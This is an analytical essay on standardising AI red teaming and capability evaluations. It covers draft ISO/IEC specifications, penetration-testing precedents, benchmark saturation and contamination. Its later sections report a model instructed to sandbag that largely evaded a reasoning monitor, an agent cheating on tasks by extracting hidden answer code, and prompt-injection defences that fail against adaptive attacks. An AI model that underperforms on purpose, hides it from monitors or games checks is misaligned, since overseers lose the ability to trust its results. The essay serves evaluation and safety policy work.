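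Both projects are for technical specifications and were still at an early stage in mid-2026. ISO and IEC registered 42119-7 in April 2025, and DIN's German project page, *Artificial intelligence*, still listed it as an approved work item in late August 2026. Work on 42119-8 began in September 2025, according to DIN. A working group had prepared a draft by June 2026, but ISO still listed the project at the same stage as 42119-7. An overview of AI testing in the same series was published in November 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2025), which describes it as applying existing software-testing standards to AI.

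The British standards body, BSI, published a proposal for comment called *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8 Artificial intelligence*. The proposed standard would set out what an assessment should achieve without fixing technical details such as "minimum number of prompts", so it avoids one obvious way of freezing a test.

The proposal's scope is more likely to become outdated. It limits red teaming to attacks made through prompts, because that is mainly how governments and companies red team today. It leaves out data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs that data from the model. It also covers only text answers, although the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so by acting on computers. The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0*, which the software security community OWASP published in October 2026,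 already covers AI agents and systems that handle more than text.

Fixed metrics could also enter 42119-8 indirectly, because the proposed standard would rely on normative references to ISO/IEC 23282, the draft on evaluating language systems.

### Which parts can be fixed

Scope and access are among the easier parts of red teaming to standardise. A standard can require the developer to state which version it submitted, which safeguards were switched on and what the testers were not allowed to touch. A buyer could then spot a gap like the missing network component in the 1995 rating of Windows NT. The standard can also require the developer to explain its safeguards to the testers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of defences for language models, recommends this for human red teaming because well-informed attackers provide the most demanding test.

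Competence is harder to define. The EU's code of practice gives three years' experience as one example of a suitable qualification, but few people have that much red-teaming experience. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 people who create or use red-teaming datasets. Six had worked on red teaming for about two years, seven for one year, and many for only a few months.

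Organisers could instead select testers by what they can do. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes an online exercise, open to any adult living in the US, in which 457 people enrolled. The organisers then chose the team for a second, in-person exercise from the 30 highest scorers. A standard could require a qualifying round like this, though people who prepare for the qualifier may be good only at that kind of task.

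A standard can easily set a minimum testing time. But the minimum may become the norm, because extra days bring a developer no extra legal credit. Reporting when testers found each weakness would reduce this problem. If they were still finding serious weaknesses on the last day, the exercise was probably too short.

Record-keeping matters more for AI than for most software, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If an attack works one time in five, a tester who tries it three times has about a 51% chance of seeing only failures (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). A report that the attack failed is therefore nearly useless without the number of attempts. A standard can require testers to report how many times they tried each attack, including the attacks that never worked.

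A standard can only partly settle what counts as a successful attack. Some of the people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had seen a model refuse a request and then answer it in the same reply. Others pointed out that a model may give instructions that sound dangerous but don't work. One interviewee removed 100 copyright prompts from a well-known dataset because he disagreed with its definition of a violation. A standard could require the team to write down its definition before testing starts, which would at least stop a developer from redefining failure afterwards.

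As a compromise, a standard could fix broad categories of harm, but it should let testers choose the attacks within each one. This helps testers avoid overlooking a category on the list, but Kennedy and colleagues note a common criticism that such lists are too general to use in a particular country or setting. The lists can also create false confidence. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that some practitioners considered a dataset representative because it had examples in every category, without asking whether the categories were complete.

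A European standard on AI security, ETSI EN 304 223, already requires testing but apparently doesn't specify which attacks to try. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026) describes 13 principles that cover a system from design to retirement. According to HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard*, developers must test a system's security before release, operators must test it again before deployment, and the standard encourages the use of independent testers. HackerOne sells independent testing, so it has a reason to stress that part. Neither account mentions a compulsory list of attacks. But the chair of the responsible committee promised that organisations could have "full confidence" in systems that are "secure by design", which is more than any red-teaming exercise can justify.

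### Fixing the prompts or fixing the effort

As an illustration with invented numbers, one specification for testing a chatbot could set 500 published prompts and a maximum number of harmful answers. Another could require ten days of work by a qualified team with full information about the safeguards, and a report of everything the team tried.

Suppose the chatbot has 20 weaknesses, and the published prompts reveal eight of them. The team has a 10% chance each day of finding any particular weakness, so it has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding each one over ten days. The developer repairs whatever the test reveals. By the next year, updates have added four new weaknesses that the published prompts don't reveal.

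| | Fixed prompts | Fixed effort |
|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses in the first year | 20 | 20 |
| Found and repaired | 8 | 13 |
| Weaknesses in the second year, with four new ones | 16 | 11 |
| Found and repaired | 0 | 7 |
| Left after two years | 16 | 4 |

In the second year, the chatbot tested with fixed prompts gets a perfect result but still has 16 weaknesses. The other chatbot is now much safer, although its report lists seven new failures. A buyer who compares only the two results will choose the wrong chatbot.

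Real prompt lists may also test less than their length suggests. AdvBench, a widely used set from 2023, contains 500 prompts, but a researcher who had used it told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that many differed only superficially.

The fixed list is still useful because it is cheap, software can run it after every update, and it shows whether an old weakness has returned. A standard could require both tests, as long as a good score on the list couldn't replace the open-ended exercise.

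Results under the second specification are hard to compare, because a report of seven failures could mean a weak chatbot or a good team. A buyer can partly address this by hiring two teams to work separately and comparing their findings. Suppose one team finds ten weaknesses, the other finds eight, and four appear on both lists. The second team found 40% of the first team's weaknesses, so its eight are probably about 40% of all the weaknesses, which suggests a total of 20. Together the teams found 14, so about six remain undiscovered. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. In red teaming the estimate is usually too low, because both teams tend to find the easy weaknesses and miss the hard ones, but a buyer still learns more from it than from the number of failures alone.

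### When the testers adapt

The example assumes that a system can do well on fixed attacks and remain weak against new ones. Experiments on defences for language models support this. Some of these defences protect against jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to break its safety rules, and others against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.

*The Attacker Moves Second* reports tests of such defences using automated methods and human testers, both of which could change their approach when an attack failed. Defences with almost no successful attacks on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks. One automated method succeeded in 69% of a selected set of cases, and the human testers as a group succeeded in all of them.

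This comparison favours the humans, because a group succeeds if any of its members does. If each person had only a 10% chance of breaking a defence, a group of 50 working independently would succeed with probability 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99%. The result is no less worrying for a developer, whose product may face thousands of attackers. But red-teaming results are hard to interpret without knowing how many people took part and how long they tried, which is a good argument for specifying both in a standard.

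*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive testing more directly. The researchers first tested defences for AI agents with attacks fixed in advance, then used automated procedures to revise the attacks based on the results. Defences with low failure rates in the fixed test failed in up to 50% of cases in the adaptive one.

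The 50% figure is the worst result for any of these defences, not the average. The adaptive tests used only 40 cases for each model, drawn from those already known to be vulnerable, because running every attack on every case would have cost too much. Even without that selection, 40 cases would give only a rough estimate. The researchers were presenting their own defence, so they had a reason to show that existing ones were inadequate. Still, the main finding agrees with *The Attacker Moves Second*, and a standard that accepted a fixed set of attacks would have approved defences that fail against attackers who adapt.

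Adaptive tests don't prove safety either. *The Attacker Moves Second* treats surviving automated attacks as necessary but not sufficient. If a standard specified one official automated attacker, developers could train against it until it failed, and the standard would again have a fixed test.

### Penetration testing as a precedent

Computer security has decades of experience with a similar problem. In a penetration test, an organisation has people try to break into its own systems. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace organised red teams in this field to the NSA, which in the 1980s began using independent evaluators to simulate attackers. NIST later included red-team exercises in its catalogue of security controls, where it asks organisations to imitate attackers but lets them choose the exercise.

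The payment card industry went further and made penetration tests compulsory for many companies that handle card data, at least once a year and after major changes. This created a steady market for testers, but also demand for the cheapest test that would satisfy an assessor. Critics complained that some suppliers were selling automated scans for known flaws as penetration tests, and in 2015 the industry's standards council published guidance on the difference.

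The US retailer Target became the best-known example of the standard's limits. Assessors certified it as compliant in September 2013, and by mid-December thieves had stolen about 40 million card numbers. The certificate covered much more than penetration testing, so the breach doesn't show that the penetration test was poor. Card companies have argued after such breaches that the victim can't have been compliant at the time. If so, the certificate is weak evidence that a company is secure now.

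European finance offers a better model for AI. The European Central Bank and national central banks published a framework for threat-led penetration testing, called TIBER-EU, in 2018. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, made such tests compulsory for selected financial firms, normally at least every three years. The test targets the systems that the firm actually uses for its business, and it has three main stages:

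1. Threat-intelligence specialists study who is likely to attack this particular firm and how.
2. Testers build scenarios from that research and spend at least 12 weeks trying to carry them out, while most of the firm's staff don't know about the test.
3. The testers and the firm's defenders go through what happened, and the firm sends its supervisor a summary and a plan for repairs.

These rules set a procedure for choosing attacks but don't specify the attacks themselves. When criminals change their methods, the next firm's research should reflect the change without any revision of the law. The supervisor also certifies that the test followed the rules, and authorities in other EU countries recognise the certificate, so a bank that operates in several countries doesn't have to repeat the test in each. Similar recognition helped keep the LD50 test in use because it protected one particular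 method, whereas in finance it protects a process that can change with the threat.

The results stay confidential, because a list of a bank's weaknesses would help criminals. But this means outsiders can't tell whether the tests prevent break-ins, just as nobody could tell whether Common Criteria evaluations made products safer. The tests are also expensive, and a three-year interval would be far too long for a developer that releases a new model every few months.

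AI models differ from bank computers in ways that limit what a standard can borrow from bank security testing. SC Media's *AI Red Teamings versus traditional Application Security testing* points out that penetration testers normally expect the same input to produce the same output, which isn't true of AI models. Testers can still report how often an attack works, so the article's conclusion that reproducible attacks are impossible with standard methods is too strong. Defining success may be a bigger problem, because experts may disagree about whether a chatbot's answer was harmful, while everyone can agree on whether a tester reached a bank's payment system.

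### Comparability and its critics

Supporters of a common method are responding to a real problem. The proposal for 42119-8 describes current assessment methods as fragmented and inconsistent, and reports that industry, including model developers, is increasingly asking for standardisation. If one developer reports three successful attacks and another reports 30, the second may just have hired better testers. Without common rules, a developer can also report fewer successful attacks by testing less.

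Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming began as a way of questioning a whole plan, and that AI companies have reduced it to looking for flaws in finished models. They want red teams involved at every stage, starting with whether a problem needs AI at all. They also cite earlier research that found no agreement on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of AI red teaming, which raises the concern that some exercises are mostly for show.

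Supporters can reply that a lack of agreement is a reason to write a standard. They can also point out that the proposal for 42119-8 treats red teaming as one method among several and plans to describe each method's limitations. These replies answer the complaint that red teaming is poorly defined reasonably well, but not the complaint that it is too narrow. A document that defines red teaming as attacking a chatbot through prompts gives companies an official reason not to do any broader red teaming.

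The broader version of red teaming that critics propose is harder to check. An auditor can verify that a team spent ten days attacking a model, but can't easily verify that it seriously questioned whether the company should have built the product. A standard could require someone to ask that question and record the answer, but some companies would treat this as paperwork.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Majumdar and colleagues accept that much of what people call AI red teaming could be structured and automated with established security methods, but they reserve the term for work that needs "an alchemist mindset". A committee could follow this distinction by standardising the routine checks under a different name, so that a developer who passed them couldn't claim to have been red-teamed.

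Kennedy and colleagues belong to both camps. They write that AI red teaming "lacks a coherent theoretical foundation", and they wanted their exercises to address common criticisms of in-house testing, including that teams lack diversity and use the developer's own definitions of harm. One of them works at the Singapore agency whose testing frameworks 42119-8 builds on. With that agency, they ran an exercise on cultural bias that covered nine countries and languages, and they present its method as one that other countries could use. Organisers there could copy the procedure while local testers supply attacks based on their own language and customs. The paper gives no figures on whether public teams find more problems than in-house ones.

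A committee that only wrote down common practice would probably produce too weak a standard. Of the 22 people whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, 19 tested models with single prompts, although some failures appear only in longer conversations. None had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming. Most were doctoral students and only three came from industry, so practice at AI companies may be better. ISO/IEC 42119-7 is better suited to a broader approach, because its planned scope covers all AI systems and the role of red teaming throughout their lifecycle. The project was still at an early stage in August 2026, so the critics had time to influence the text.

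## How fast AI evaluation changed from 2022 to 2026, against the revision cycles of standards

ISO and IEC registered their red-teaming project in April 2025, and it was still at an early stage in late August 2026. Over roughly the same period, the best score on one research-level mathematics test rose from about 5% to almost 100%. Several of the best-known AI tests have gone out of date in less time than a committee usually needs to write a standard, though not every test goes out of date this quickly.

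### From exam questions to simulated networks

In 2022, most tests of language models resembled school exams. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions from subjects such as law and medicine. In one common scoring method, evaluators compare the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A to D, so the model doesn't have to write an answer. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) describes MMLU as a former gold standard that leading models have effectively solved.

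One of the first tests for dangerous capabilities took place before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became the non-profit METR, checked whether the model could copy itself to other computers and acquire resources without human help, and found in preliminary tests that it couldn't. That result is now only of historical interest because the model is several generations old.

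By 2024, evaluators were increasingly testing agents by giving a model tools and a task, then checking whether it completed the task. Software repair became the standard example. In 2025 METR began publishing time horizons, which express a model's ability as the length of task it can complete. Evaluators also used cyber ranges more often. These are simulated computer networks in which an agent has to carry out a whole attack instead of a single exercise.

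In 2026, top scores on several of these newer tests neared the maximum. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* concerns the third version of a benchmark that its makers keep replacing as AI improves. That version came out in March 2026, when the best models scored below 1%. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed a score of 99.9%. That run used software with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed, and the same model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software. A rule that required a "score on ARC-AGI-3" without specifying the software would therefore have allowed the same model to report scores about 37 points apart.

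### SWE-bench Verified, from launch to abandonment

SWE-bench, published in 2023, tests whether an AI system can repair real software. Each task comes from a resolved issue, such as a bug report, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the issue's description and the code from before the repair, and writes its own fix. Software then runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen, one to check that the problem is gone and the other to check that nothing else has broken.

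Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 developers screened 1,699 of them, three to a task. If any reviewer found a serious fault, OpenAI dropped the task. This removed 68% of the tasks, most often because the hidden tests might reject a correct fix. In August 2024 OpenAI published 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified. Its GPT-4o model solved 33.2% of them, compared with 16% of the original set.

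The benchmark mattered for safety as well as marketing. OpenAI used it as one of several measures of whether a model had reached the "medium" risk level for autonomy in its Preparedness Framework, an internal safety policy.

By February 2026 the top score was 80.9%, only six points higher than six months earlier. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4%:

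- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that the task didn't specify. One test looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the instructions.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things nobody had asked for. One task described a single bug, but its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies only to these unusually hard tasks, and comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set. That share is still well above the 5–10% estimated by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI had been confident in its estimate partly because three people had screened each task. If the 82 tasks were impossible to solve fairly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, leaving the leading model almost no room to improve.

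Contamination was the other problem. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to find out what they had memorized about the tasks. Each could reproduce the original human repair or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. Google's model did this when given only a task's identification number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning mentioned a setting that appeared in the project's release notes but not in the instructions. The audit doesn't show how many points this exposure added to any model's score, but the exposure makes small differences between leading models very hard to trust.

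In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. It withdrew that recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. AI agents supervised by humans found 200 broken tasks among the 731 public ones, and a separate group of engineers found 249.

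Leading scores on those public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above 70%. Scores probably exceeded that limit partly because some of the broken tasks were too easy, with tests that let incomplete fixes pass.

This time OpenAI didn't name a replacement. A standard that specified SWE-bench Verified when the benchmark launched would have needed a new test after 18 months. If the committee had then followed OpenAI's advice and switched to SWE-bench Pro, it would have needed another test five months later.

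Even without a standard, the old test stayed in use. In June 2026, the SWE-bench website still offered the 500 tasks "for reliable evaluation", though Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the benchmark "Flawed". The benchmark's name also doesn't specify which tasks are run or with what software. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks because the others don't work reliably on its computers, while OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477. When Epoch AI upgraded its test software in February 2026 and tested key models again, their scores rose significantly. A standard could specify the software too, but that specification would also have to be kept up to date.

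### FrontierMath Tier 4

Keeping a benchmark's problems secret does not guarantee that it will last. FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI, keeps nearly all its problems secret, but its hardest part lasted even less time than SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks were public.

量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report, traces AI performance on the FrontierMath benchmark from its release in November 2024, when leading models solved less than 2% of it. The mathematician Terence Tao expected the hardest problems to remain unsolved by AI for several years. In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 problems. They came mostly from professors and postdoctoral researchers, who spent weeks on short research projects and turned the results into questions with checkable answers. The best score at launch was about 5%, and Epoch AI suggested on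 its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

At first, the FrontierMath Tier 4 test was too hard to separate the best models. GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13% by solving one more problem than its nearest rival, a difference that Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* calls statistically insignificant. GPT-5.2 Pro later raised the record from 19% to 31%, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.4 Pro then reached 38%.

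In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath problems. The corrected version came out on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving 43. Scores from before and after June are therefore hard to compare. If the old answer key had marked correct answers wrong on all 19 corrected or removed problems, no model could have scored more than 62% on the original Tier 4.

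Expert mathematicians had vetted the benchmark without catching these errors. AI models had since become good enough to help find them, which is part of why they were discovered, as also happened with SWE-bench Pro. As models improve, they expose mistakes in tests as well as making the tests too easy, so a committee that adopts a benchmark today may well be adopting errors that next year's models will find.

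On the corrected set, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in June, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. By September GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, which matches solving 40 of the 41 problems that are still secret. Astra also solved the only problem that had defeated every earlier model, and 量子位 reports that Epoch AI then declared Tier 4 saturated, 14 months after its launch.

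Contamination doesn't seem to explain the rise in FrontierMath scores. OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 secret Tier 4 problems in the old version. If this access had inflated its scores, its models should have done better on those 28 than on the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI hadn't seen. The samples are small, but the difference is the opposite of what contamination would produce. Secrecy may have kept the answers from leaking, but scores still rose as the models got better at mathematics.

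A very hard benchmark won't necessarily stay useful for long either. El Filali and Bedar cite advice from Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, that the best models should score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark. Tier 4 met this condition at launch.

Epoch AI has since moved to unsolved problems. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two problems (3%), and the four other systems solved none. The test needs no answer key, which removes one source of error, but people can still make mistakes when translating a conjecture into Lean.

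### METR's 16-hour ceiling

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. To estimate it, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks METR has, the estimate depends on a few failures and an assumption about how the model would perform on longer tasks.

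METR published an updated version of the measure, *Time Horizon 1.1*, in January 2026. By May, its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current set of tasks. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had scored "at least 16 hours".

Such a result can still be useful in a rule. If a law required extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above eight hours, METR's tasks would show that this model needed them. But a regulator who wanted to know whether the next model was twice as capable might get "at least 16 hours" for both. Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive because someone has to measure how long people take to complete them. Timing three experts on a 40-hour task takes three working weeks of labor in total.

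### Review dates and replacement dates

Under the ISO/IEC Directives, the two organisations' rules of procedure, a full standard is due for review at least every five years and a technical specification within three. The table lists these periods alongside the benchmarks.

| What is counted | Months | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's recommendation of SWE-bench Pro | 5 | OpenAI withdraws it |
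| FrontierMath Tier 4, from launch | 14 | Epoch AI declares it saturated |
| SWE-bench Verified, from launch | 18 | OpenAI stops reporting it |
| EU code of practice, longest time between reviews | 24 | The Commission reviews the text |
| ISO/IEC technical specification, from publication | 36 | Members vote to keep, revise or withdraw it |
| ISO/IEC full standard, longest time between reviews | 60 | Members vote to keep, revise or withdraw it |
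| European standard, average development time | 72 (48 under the October 2026 proposal) | The standards bodies publish the new text |

The comparison makes standards bodies look faster than they are, because a review may change nothing. Members can vote to keep a document, which leaves the old method in place. If they vote to revise it, drafting begins only after the vote, unless the committee chose to start earlier. In Europe, there is a further wait for a new citation in the Official Journal.

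ISO and IEC published their overview of AI testing in November 2025 as a technical specification, so its first review is due within three years, by November 2028. If members then ask for a revision and drafting takes two years, the new edition will appear in November 2030, and the 2025 method will have stayed in force for five years.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) should remain fairly useful as AI changes, because it bases the choice of tests on each system's risks. Its references to two general software-testing standards are undated, unlike the reference in FIPS 140-3, so the latest editions always apply. However, its headings for specialist AI tests cover data quality, models and older rule-based systems but not agents, so evaluators may have to look elsewhere for help with agents until 2030.

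### How much of a method's power is left

A simple calculation shows why a slow start and a long life are such a bad combination. Suppose a test loses half its power to distinguish between AI systems every *h* months. It is already *a* months old when a standard containing it takes effect, and it stays in force for *R* months. After *t* months in force, the share of its original power that remains is 2^(−(a+t)/h). The average over the whole period in force is:

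h/(R ln 2) × (2^(−a/h) − 2^(−(a+R)/h))

With *h* = 12, a test that is two years old when the standard takes effect has already halved twice, to 25%. Five years later it has less than 1% left, and the average over those five years is about 7%. The table gives the averages for this and two faster cycles. The middle row would roughly fit the EU's code of practice if the code named a test and the Commission replaced that test on time at every two-year review.

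| Age at the start and time in force | h = 12 months | h = 24 months | h = 120 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months old, in force for 60 | 7% | 24% | 74% |
| 11 months old, in force for 24 | 29% | 53% | 88% |
| 6 months old, in force for 12 | 51% | 71% | 93% |

Drafting standards faster and revising them more often helps much more than doing either alone. With *h* = 12, a committee that cuts the test's starting age from 24 months to six but still keeps the test for five years raises the average from 7% to 20%. If it leaves the starting age at 24 months but replaces the test every year, the average is 18%. Doing both raises it to 51%. The faster drafting that the Commission's reform of European standards aims for would therefore do little for AI tests unless revisions also became more frequent.

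The value of *h* is an assumption. SWE-bench Verified and Tier 4 may not be typical, since they are famous partly because they failed so visibly. A test's power to separate models also doesn't fade smoothly. Tier 4 was too hard to separate the best models in its first months and too easy 14 months after launch, so it was most useful somewhere in between. Once a test becomes a compliance target, gaming and evaluation awareness could shorten its useful life further.

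The last column of the table is for principles of good measurement, which age far more slowly than test items. For example, when OpenAI launched SWE-bench Verified in 2024, it warned that fixed datasets have inherent limits and that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks. It also advised evaluators to allow for the software around a model, because GPT-4's score on an easier version of SWE-bench had ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the software used. The warnings and advice still held when OpenAI stopped using the benchmark's 500 tasks 18 months later.

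El Filali and Bedar think regulators have avoided prescribing tests because they know detailed rules would soon be obsolete. A standard that listed the 500 tasks would belong in the table's first column, while one that required developers to check whether the test was in their model's training data would probably belong in the last.

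## Which AI evaluations lose value fastest as compliance targets

If a law made every kind of AI evaluation compulsory tomorrow, some would probably stop being informative within one model release, while others might stay useful for years. Five properties explain much of the difference:

- Whether the content is public. A developer can train a model on published questions or on close imitations of them.
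- Whether the convenient score is also the honest one. On a mathematics benchmark, a developer wants a high score, and trying harder also gives a truer picture of the model's ability. In a test for dangerous skills, it wants a low score, which it can get by not trying very hard.
- Whether the model can recognise the test and adjust its behaviour.
- What a fresh version costs. New questions can replace leaked ones, but only if someone can afford to write them often enough.
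- Whether an outside outcome can check the result, as drivers' fuel records did for Europe's emissions test.

### Public benchmarks and leaderboards

Developers can inflate a score even when nobody can memorise the questions. On Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, visitors enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The votes determine each model's rating, much as game results determine a chess player's.

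Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million of these comparisons in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models shortly before releasing Llama 4, and that the site let some developers publish only their best result. To see how much this could matter, they entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

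In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the leaderboard's operator, LMArena, attributes such differences to statistical noise and states that any developer may test privately. But noise lets a developer gain points by testing many models and publishing only the best score. Suppose a developer enters 27 identical models and each score has a margin of error of 20 points. The best of the 27 will, on average, score about 20 points too high. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but this calculation doesn't depend on their motives.

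According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, by April 2026 the site listed only generally available models. On its own, this rule doesn't stop a developer from testing many versions and releasing whichever scores best.

Training on material similar to a test can also raise a model's score. Singh and colleagues replaced ordinary training examples with data from the site, keeping the total amount of training fixed. When the site's share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. This is contamination in a loose sense, because the model learned the style of the test without seeing its questions.

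Direct exposure is harder to rule out when a benchmark uses historical material, as SWE-bench Verified does. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The model might have read about those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another version using flaws from the previous three months. Fresh material is easier to find in software security than in research mathematics because people keep discovering new flaws.

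Secrecy helps, but Manheim points out in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that it also leaves the public and policymakers knowing less about the method.

Capability benchmarks lose value more slowly as compliance targets because a high score still usually requires some real ability. Safety benchmarks have less of this protection. Research cited in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* found that safety scores often rise with a model's general ability, so a developer could meet a safety target just by building a more powerful model.

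### Refusal tests and fixed attack sets

A refusal test gives a model harmful requests and counts how often it declines. The simplest way to get a perfect score is to build a model that refuses almost everything, so the test is informative only alongside a second test made of harmless requests that look suspicious. A developer that has to pass both tests can still train on the published requests.

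OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, says that the company's older refusal tests had become fairly saturated. OpenAI now also tests with difficult conversations modelled on real use. ChatGPT users supply new examples every day, and their conversations after release show whether the test results hold up. But only OpenAI has these conversations, so a regulator would have to rely on the company for both the test and the check.

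Fixed attack sets wear out in a similar way. OpenAI has retired two of its tests for prompt injection because recent models had saturated them. The main internal test now uses attacks from an automated attacker, and the company also trains its models against automated attackers. Two results suggest how much this familiarity may matter:

| Test of prompt injection | Earlier result | Astra |
|---|---|---|
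| OpenAI's automated attacks, share that succeeded | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Attacks collected by Gray Swan, a security company, estimated success within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

Failures fell about 18-fold on the familiar internal test and threefold on the outside one. The tests use different attacks and count failures differently, so training may explain only part of this difference. The threefold improvement also shows that training against one attacker can protect against others. But a regulator who saw only the internal test would think the problem was nearly solved. Attackers who adapt would make the difference between the two results even larger.

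### Why dangerous-capability tests are special

Developers have to do some work to pass a refusal test, but they can pass a test for dangerous skills by putting less effort into the testing. A model may score low only because it refused to answer, had poor tools, ran out of time or received a badly worded prompt. A careless test of a dangerous model can therefore produce the same score as a careful test of a safe one.

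One of OpenAI's biology tests shows how much a score can depend on how evaluators count refusals. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge someone would need to create a biological threat, and OpenAI's warning threshold is 80%. Astra answered 38 correctly, or 63.33%, but it declined to answer many of the questions fully. When OpenAI counted every such response as a success, the score rose to 54 out of 60, or 90%.

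The model's real ability is somewhere between these figures. The model would have reached the threshold by answering ten of those 16 questions correctly. The questions have never been published, so contamination can't explain the result, and keeping them secret didn't prevent the problem. OpenAI reported both scores and treated the model as highly capable in biology. If a rule had required only "the score", another developer in the same position could have reported only 63.33%.

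A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to do badly on a test of hazardous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. Another AI system, acting as a monitor, then read the models' written reasoning for signs of deliberate failure. When the models were also told to avoid detection, the monitor caught nearly 100% of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate failures but fewer than 11% of Astra's. The experiment doesn't show that Astra has ever done this without instructions. Still, OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag.

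Real-world outcomes offer little help in checking a low score, because the clearest proof that it was wrong would be a successful attack, and people want to find the error before an attack happens.

### Agent tasks and the treatment of cheating

In an agent task, the model may pass the automated check of its result without doing the work. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run on the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

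METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on what it did with the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Under the usual rule, GPT-5.6 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and worse than Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR considered none of its three estimates robust. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, relying partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

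The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, makes sense for comparing models because a cheating agent hasn't done the task. But if a law attached duties to any time horizon above, say, 20 hours, the same rule would make a cheating model less likely to exceed the threshold, since each detected attempt lowers its score. Counting cheating as success could instead put a weak model that exploits bugs above the threshold. A standard would have to define cheating and specify in advance how to score it. METR thinks the wording of the task can also affect how often a model cheats.

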